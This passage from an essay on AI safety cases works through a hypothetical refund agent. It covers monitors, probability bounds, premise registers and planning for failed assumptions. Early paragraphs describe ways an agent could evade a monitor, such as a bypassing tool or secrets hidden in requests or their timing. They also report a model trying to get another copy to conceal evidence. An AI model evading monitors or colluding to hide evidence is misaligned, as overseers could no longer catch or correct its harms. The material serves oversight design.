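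If an agent acquires a tool that bypasses the monitor, the theorem no longer applies. The operator cannot rely on screening every new tool in advance, because no method can always predict whether a tool will take a forbidden action. Someone could write a tool that runs another program and takes a forbidden action only if that program finishes, and no method can predict whether every program finishes. David and colleagues therefore require new tools to run in a sandbox that sends all their effects through the monitor, similar to the isolation that Ciliberto and colleagues require.

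A monitor can miss some harm even when it observes every effect. An agent could hide a secret in the text of a permitted request, or in the delays between requests. The refund agent is a simpler case. A monitor can stop it from paying 250 euros without approval, but cannot distinguish a correct refund of 150 euros from a wrong one, because both produce the same payment instruction.

### When the new premise is easier to defend

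The checks for the refund agent replace its premises roughly as follows.

| Check | Premise it supports | Premise it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor on the agent's permissions | The agent can move money only through the refund tool | The list of permissions covers every way to move money |
| Threshold for quick reviews | Reviewers read what they approve | Someone is reading a request while it is open |
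| Attestation of the language model | The supplier runs the tested version | Nobody has extracted the hardware's key |
| Manager's signed statement | The call centre reviews every large refund | The manager knows what the reviewers do and reports it truthfully |
| Random sample of recordings | Reviewers miss fewer than 0.5% | The sample is random and later months are similar |

The monitor on permissions is probably the best exchange in the table. Engineers can read the whole list, test it with a forbidden tool, and control any changes to it. David and colleagues defend their own monitor on similar grounds, since it is small enough to audit, unlike a language model. The manager's statement is a worse exchange because the retailer knows little more about the manager than about the reviewers. The statement becomes more useful if the retailer sometimes inspects the records.

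The check must also be able to fail separately from the premise. The chance that a premise fails and nobody notices is:

P(premise fails) × P(check misses the failure | premise fails)

Suppose reviews break down in 5% of months and the check misses 5% of those breakdowns. The retailer then has an unnoticed breakdown in 0.25% of months. If the same software fault stops both the reviews and the check, the figure is 5%, the same as with no check, even though the check works in the other 95% of months.

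A capable model may cause such a joint failure itself. OpenAI's monitoring caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, including attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed, but it would worry if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks outsiders cannot settle whether this has happened with tests before release and would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

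The bank independently records every payment, so the retailer can check the refund log against records that the agent cannot easily influence.

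## Deciding what to do with premises that stay unchecked

The retailer can compare its refund log with the bank's records, but it can't rule out that a thief will log in with a customer's password or that an engineer will connect a voucher tool in May. To decide whether to use the agent anyway, the retailer needs to know how much these possibilities add to the risk.

### What doubt about premises adds to the risk

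Let A mean that all the premises hold, and let harm mean that the retailer wrongly refunds more than 10,000 euros in a month. Then:

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

Since no probability is greater than 1, it follows that:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | A) + P(not A)

Suppose the developer's tests support a 0.1% chance of harm in a month when P1 to P4 all hold. P2, as repaired in earlier sections, is that people review at least 99.5% of refunds above 200 euros and stop at least 84% of the wrong ones. The retailer thinks each premise has a 0.5% chance of failing in a given month, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 2%. The retailer estimates a 30% chance of harm in a month when at least one fails.

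| Case | Chance of harm in a month |
|---|---|
| The figures above | 0.7% |
| More tests reduce the 0.1% to zero | 0.6% |
| Better checks halve the doubt about every premise | 0.4% |
| Nobody knows what happens if a premise fails | Up to 2.1% |

About six sevenths of the 0.7% comes from months in which a premise fails, so no amount of testing the agent with all the premises in place could bring the total below 0.6%.

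Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might threaten humanity. They used A to mean that the whole safety argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

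Doubt about an argument could also mean the risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and his co-authors reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Almost any other value is also higher than the refund agent's 0.1%.

Their version also covers mistakes in the analysis, which the retailer's calculation leaves out. They cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use. If there is a 1% chance that the developer's 0.1% comes from such a mistake, the upper limit rises from 2.1% to 3.1%. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's flaws would reduce this doubt but never remove it.

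### Premises that fail together

The 2% is an upper limit however the premises are related. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1.985%. If they always fail together, it is 0.5%, but the harm is likely to be worse. For example, one faulty update could switch off the login check, the hold on large refunds and the log. If that made harm certain, the total would be about 0.6%, close to the original 0.7%.

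Dependence matters much more when one safeguard is supposed to back up another, or when a check is supposed to catch a false premise. Suppose a forged receipt can succeed only if both the reviewers and the fraud team fail, and each fails in 0.5% of months. If the same staff shortages cause both teams' failures, they fail together in 0.5% of months, 200 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

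Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, gives two examples of this mistake. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had several ways to control a blowout, but a single cause could disable them all. Engineers had treated the O-rings that sealed the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets as independent of each other. Tests disproved this years before the fatal launch, but nobody recorded the result in the database at the centre where managers decided to launch.

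Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show that confidence in a conclusion can vary widely depending on how its supporting claims combine. They take three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. If the conclusion needs all three and nobody knows how they are related, the doubts add up to 45%, and confidence in the conclusion may be as low as 55%. If the claims are independent ways of ruling out the same worry, confidence in the conclusion is 99.7%.

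Adding up doubts works for the refund agent because the doubts are small. Barrett and colleagues studied a claim that a developer would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within a week. The claim depended on three steps, in which they had 48%, 81% and 56% confidence. The doubts add up to 115%, so adding them guarantees nothing about the claim. Multiplying the three confidence figures gives 22%, but Barrett and colleagues worried that the steps weren't independent, since the same team and budget might support all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that multiplying was correct here, because each figure was already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. When its doubts are large, the retailer can also multiply, using estimates of how likely each premise is to hold if the previous ones do.

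### The objection that the numbers are guesses

The retailer can measure how many reviews its staff miss, but it can't measure the chance that an engineer will connect a new tool next May, so its 0.5% is a guess. In a NASA review, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in a safety case gives trustworthy results. The inventors of these methods usually supported them with one example that gave a plausible answer, instead of an experiment.

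Graydon and Holloway also found examples with implausible answers. In one, engineers argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 85% to 0.01%, confidence that the system is safe falls only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers should check the logic before calculating, and would then reject an argument whose list is almost certainly incomplete. Their own formula would give 0.009%. This reply deals with the example, but they also rely on worked examples, so the complaint about missing evidence still applies.

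They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. The managers of the Challenger launch, however, trusted numerical risk estimates over their engineers' concerns.

According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on the risk of catastrophe from AI, people have to use rough and contested probabilities whenever they cannot avoid a choice. The retailer cannot avoid one, because keeping its refunds manual is also a choice and also leads to losses.

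The retailer can rely less on its guesses by working out which values would change its decision. Suppose it will tolerate a 1% chance of harm per month. If a failed premise leads to harm 30% of the time, the retailer can tolerate a 3% chance that some premise fails, so it does not need to know whether that chance is 1% or 2%. If it knows nothing about what happens after a failure, it can tolerate only a 0.9% chance of one. It may therefore learn more from studying the effects of a failure than from refining its estimate of how likely one is.

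Leveson distrusts such probabilities altogether. She writes that Boeing assumed the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 airliner would fail once in 10 million flight hours, but there were two failures in the first 52,000. She would ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. This avoids false precision, but all four of the retailer's premises could plausibly fail. The retailer still needs some idea of the likely harm from each to decide which to deal with first.

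### From redesign to refusal

The best response to a doubtful premise is to redesign the system so that its safety no longer depends on that premise. For example, the refund tool could hold payment for returned goods until the warehouse has scanned the parcel. The retailer would no longer need reviewers to spot forged return receipts, but it would need warehouse staff to check what is in the box. Redesign often replaces one premise with another, so it is worthwhile only if the new premise is easier to defend.

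If the retailer cannot remove the premise, it can still reduce the harm done when the premise fails. If reviewers stop opening requests, ten wrong large refunds go out every six days, which is enough to break the limit. But if the refund tool stopped paying large refunds whenever the previous day's records showed that reviewers had skipped requests, the retailer would lose only about 500 euros before payments stopped.

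If limits like this reduced the chance of harm after any failure from 30% to 5%, the total would fall from 0.7% to 0.2%. Removing all doubt about one premise would reduce it only to 0.55%. Redesign is the most effective way to handle a single premise, but a limit that works whichever premise fails can reduce the total by more.

Leveson gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, where engineers built the sea wall to withstand likely events. If they had also planned for the worst case, they would have designed the plant to keep some power even if water came over the wall. Limits also help against dangers that nobody can describe in advance. Barrett and colleagues note that nobody can properly estimate the risk of missing a kind of cyberattack that doesn't exist yet. They suggest relying more on a system's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from such an attack.

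The retailer can also narrow the deployment. If the agent handled only refunds of 200 euros or less, the claim would no longer depend on P2. Staff would decide the larger refunds themselves, which would take about 83 hours a month instead of the 33 they spend on reviews. If the developer only excludes large refunds from its claim while the agent continues to pay them, the claim is more accurate but the retailer loses just as much money.

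The remaining choices are to make someone responsible for the premise, to accept the risk, or not to deploy the agent.

### A promise to pay is no evidence

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto and colleagues use four labels to show how the parties to a contract have dealt with each condition it depends on.

| Label | Meaning | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A mathematical argument derives the condition from stated premises | The refund tool's code cannot pay more than 200 euros without an approval |
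| Assigned responsibility | A named party commits to keeping the condition true and answers for failures | A call centre agrees to review every large refund |
| Mitigation | Tests, checks or monitoring make a failure less likely or less harmful | The refund tool stops paying large refunds after skipped reviews |
| Accepted risk | The parties know about a possible failure and go ahead anyway | A thief may use a customer's password |

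A condition can have several labels. The call centre can be responsible for the reviews, for instance, while the retailer also monitors them.

"Assigned responsibility" is the easiest label to misread. If the call centre agrees to pay for any failure, that settles who bears the loss, but, as Ciliberto and colleagues point out, it doesn't replace evidence that the call centre does its work. The promise to pay affects the chance of harm only if it changes what the call centre does.

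Suppose the call centre saves 1,000 euros a month by skipping the reviews and has to pay 5,000 euros if the retailer finds out. If the retailer detects one such month in ten, the expected penalty is 500 euros a month, so the call centre gains by skipping the reviews. To remove that gain, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000 euros, or the retailer would have to detect more than one such month in five.

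If records can reveal a failure, the contract can make the payment automatic. For example, a mismatch between the payment instructions and the provider's statement could release money from a deposit. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that this mechanism can also go wrong, so it needs the same analysis as the rest. If no available observation can reveal the failure, a penalty can't work either, and the parties have to find more evidence or explicitly accept the risk.

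### Accepting a risk, or declining to deploy

A residual doubt is a specific, unresolved doubt about a safety case that someone has assessed and knowingly accepted. Because people may be wrong to judge a doubt harmless, Bloomfield and Rushby require them to consider how likely that mistake is and what its worst consequence would be, and to show that the resulting risk is below a set threshold.

Small doubts also add up. If a program that checks software leaves ten warnings for people to judge, the risk may be acceptable, but a hundred may be too many. Similarly, the retailer might accept one reviewer occasionally approving a request without reading it, but it should count how many reviewers do so.

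The retailer should also state the period for which it accepts a risk. If the months are independent, a 0.7% chance of breaking the limit each month means about a 4% chance of breaking it at least once in six months. Whoever accepts the risk should see both figures.

If the risk remains too high, the retailer should not deploy the agent. It can judge this by comparing the agent with its own staff. Suppose staff broke the limit in 1% of months when they handled all refunds. At 0.7%, the agent is an improvement. But if the retailer doesn't know what happens when a premise fails, the agent's risk could be as high as 2.1%, and the retailer has no grounds for calling it safer.

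The case for declining is stronger when the possible harm is a catastrophe, even an unlikely one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* defends the principle that the greater a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be for people to take it seriously. One objection is that someone could then block almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. The paper replies that this does not apply to AI, because people who warn of an AI disaster do not claim that its probability is tiny. This reply works only if those people have good reasons for their probability estimates, so their arguments still need to be examined.

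### Watching for signs that a premise is weakening

Even if the retailer can't confirm a premise, it can watch for events that make the premise less likely to be true. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method for this. The research organisation RAND developed it for the US Army when the Cold War had just ended and the army could no longer plan for a single most likely future.

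Planners first identify the assumptions whose failure would significantly change the plan. They then work out which could plausibly fail within the planning period. For each of those, they define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Suppose the second retailer relies on the premise that its call centre's staff read each request.

| Term | Meaning | Example for the call centre |
|---|---|---|
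| Signpost | An event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption has become more or less likely to fail | The call centre cuts its number of reviewers by half |
| Shaping action | An action that helps keep the assumption true | The retailer pays for each hour of review instead of each request closed |
| Hedging action | A preparation in case the assumption fails | The retailer trains three of its own staff to take over the reviews |

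In a 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar illustrates the difference between shaping and hedging with someone who is relying on an unreliable car to get to a dinner date. Having the car repaired is shaping, while asking a neighbour beforehand whether theirs is available is hedging.

Dewar also warns that organisations forget the assumptions behind plans that have worked. In late 2000, he and his colleagues told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to assume the economy would keep booming. The planner was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished considering it.

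That story illustrates the method but doesn't show that it prevents losses. The 1993 report concedes that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and judges this one by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, because planners may find a method useful even if it misses important assumptions.

Leveson adapted the method for safety engineering. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety assumption has failed or become dangerously weak, and that someone needs to act. Engineers choose signposts in advance for changes they expect, and plan a response to each. She adds assumption checking, in which managers regularly ask whether each assumption still holds, so that they catch changes nobody expected. For P3, a planned upgrade of the payment software would be a signpost. A monthly check might reveal that an engineer had connected a tool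 without telling anyone.

Each indicator should correspond to a particular assumption. Leveson writes that NASA's shuttle programme collected 600 metrics a month before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and that none of them helped to predict the loss.

An indicator is also useless if nobody acts on it. Two years before the 1984 toxic gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, one of the worst industrial accidents in history, an audit found that many of the plant's safety devices did not work. The company did not make sure that anyone fixed them. When staff switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, they also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. The retailer would be doing something similar if it raised the refund agent's threshold for quick reviews from 5% to 10% because the alarm kept going off. It should therefore decide in advance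 how to respond to each indicator, and someone outside the payments team should approve any change to a threshold.

### Who may accept a risk to other people

The retailer may accept a 0.7% chance of losing its own money. But suppose it runs an online marketplace and deducts each refund from an independent seller's earnings. The retailer would then save on staff while the sellers bore the losses from wrong refunds. If it wrote "accepted risk" beside a premise, it would be accepting that risk on the sellers' behalf.

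The retailer could ask the sellers to agree, but it would have to tell them how large the risk is and give them a realistic way to refuse. It could also pay for wrong refunds itself, so that it again bore the risk it had accepted. Compensation is a good remedy here because the sellers' loss is financial and can be repaid. Compensation could not make up for a death, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to pay.

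Ciliberto and colleagues recognise that an agreement can benefit both parties while harming other people. They suggest that some contracts might need extra approval or disclosure, but leave open who should have the authority to decide.

Requiring consent from everyone who might be harmed would be unworkable; a carmaker, for example, could not ask every pedestrian. Societies usually let a public body set the acceptable level of risk, and standards then specify how much work engineers must do to meet it. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI, so developers had to decide for themselves how much work was enough. A developer that does this judges its own argument and profits from deployment, while others bear much of the risk. I think a developer can properly accept risks to its own business this way, but a public body should decide whether to accept severe risks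 to everyone else.

That body would also need outsiders to examine the argument, because it can't judge a low risk estimate by the number alone. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) concludes that the upper limit on the Large Hadron Collider's risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed. Outsiders can find such flaws. Barrett and colleagues mention an external review of a missile defence system in which the reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch, partly because they were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

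### The refund agent's premise register

Ciliberto and colleagues recommend that before signing a contract, the parties record each remaining premise, the evidence for it, who is responsible for it, and what they will do if it fails. It also helps to add a warning sign for each premise, so that whoever is responsible knows when to act. The register below is for the first retailer, which employs its own reviewers.

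| Premise | Evidence | Owner | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: requests come only from logged-in customers | Software checks every request for a login, and test requests without one fail. Nothing shows who typed the password | Head of the web team | A sudden rise in password resets before refund requests | Pay refunds only to the card used for the order, and ask affected customers to confirm their requests |
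| P2: people review at least 99.5% of refunds above 200 euros and stop at least 84% of the wrong ones | Times at which reviewers opened requests, a random sample of screen recordings, and results from planted errors | Head of payments | Reviewers close more than 5% of requests within 30 seconds, or a sale is about to start | Hold all large refunds until there are enough reviewers, then repeat the planted-error test |
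| P3: the agent can move money only through the refund tool | An approved list of permissions that software checks every minute, and a weekly test with a forbidden tool | Head of engineering | A planned change to the payment software, or a weekly test that sets off no alarm | Suspend the agent until an engineer has tested every way it can move money |
| P4: every refund is logged | A daily comparison of the log with the bank's records | Accountant | A payment in the bank's records that is missing from the log | Suspend the agent, and count the payment as a wrong refund until someone explains it |

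The finance director signs the register, because the retailer bears the losses. By signing, the director accepts two risks that the evidence doesn't cover: a thief may use a customer's password, and fraudsters may invent a forgery unlike any of the planted errors. The director's acceptance ends when the developer's claim ends.
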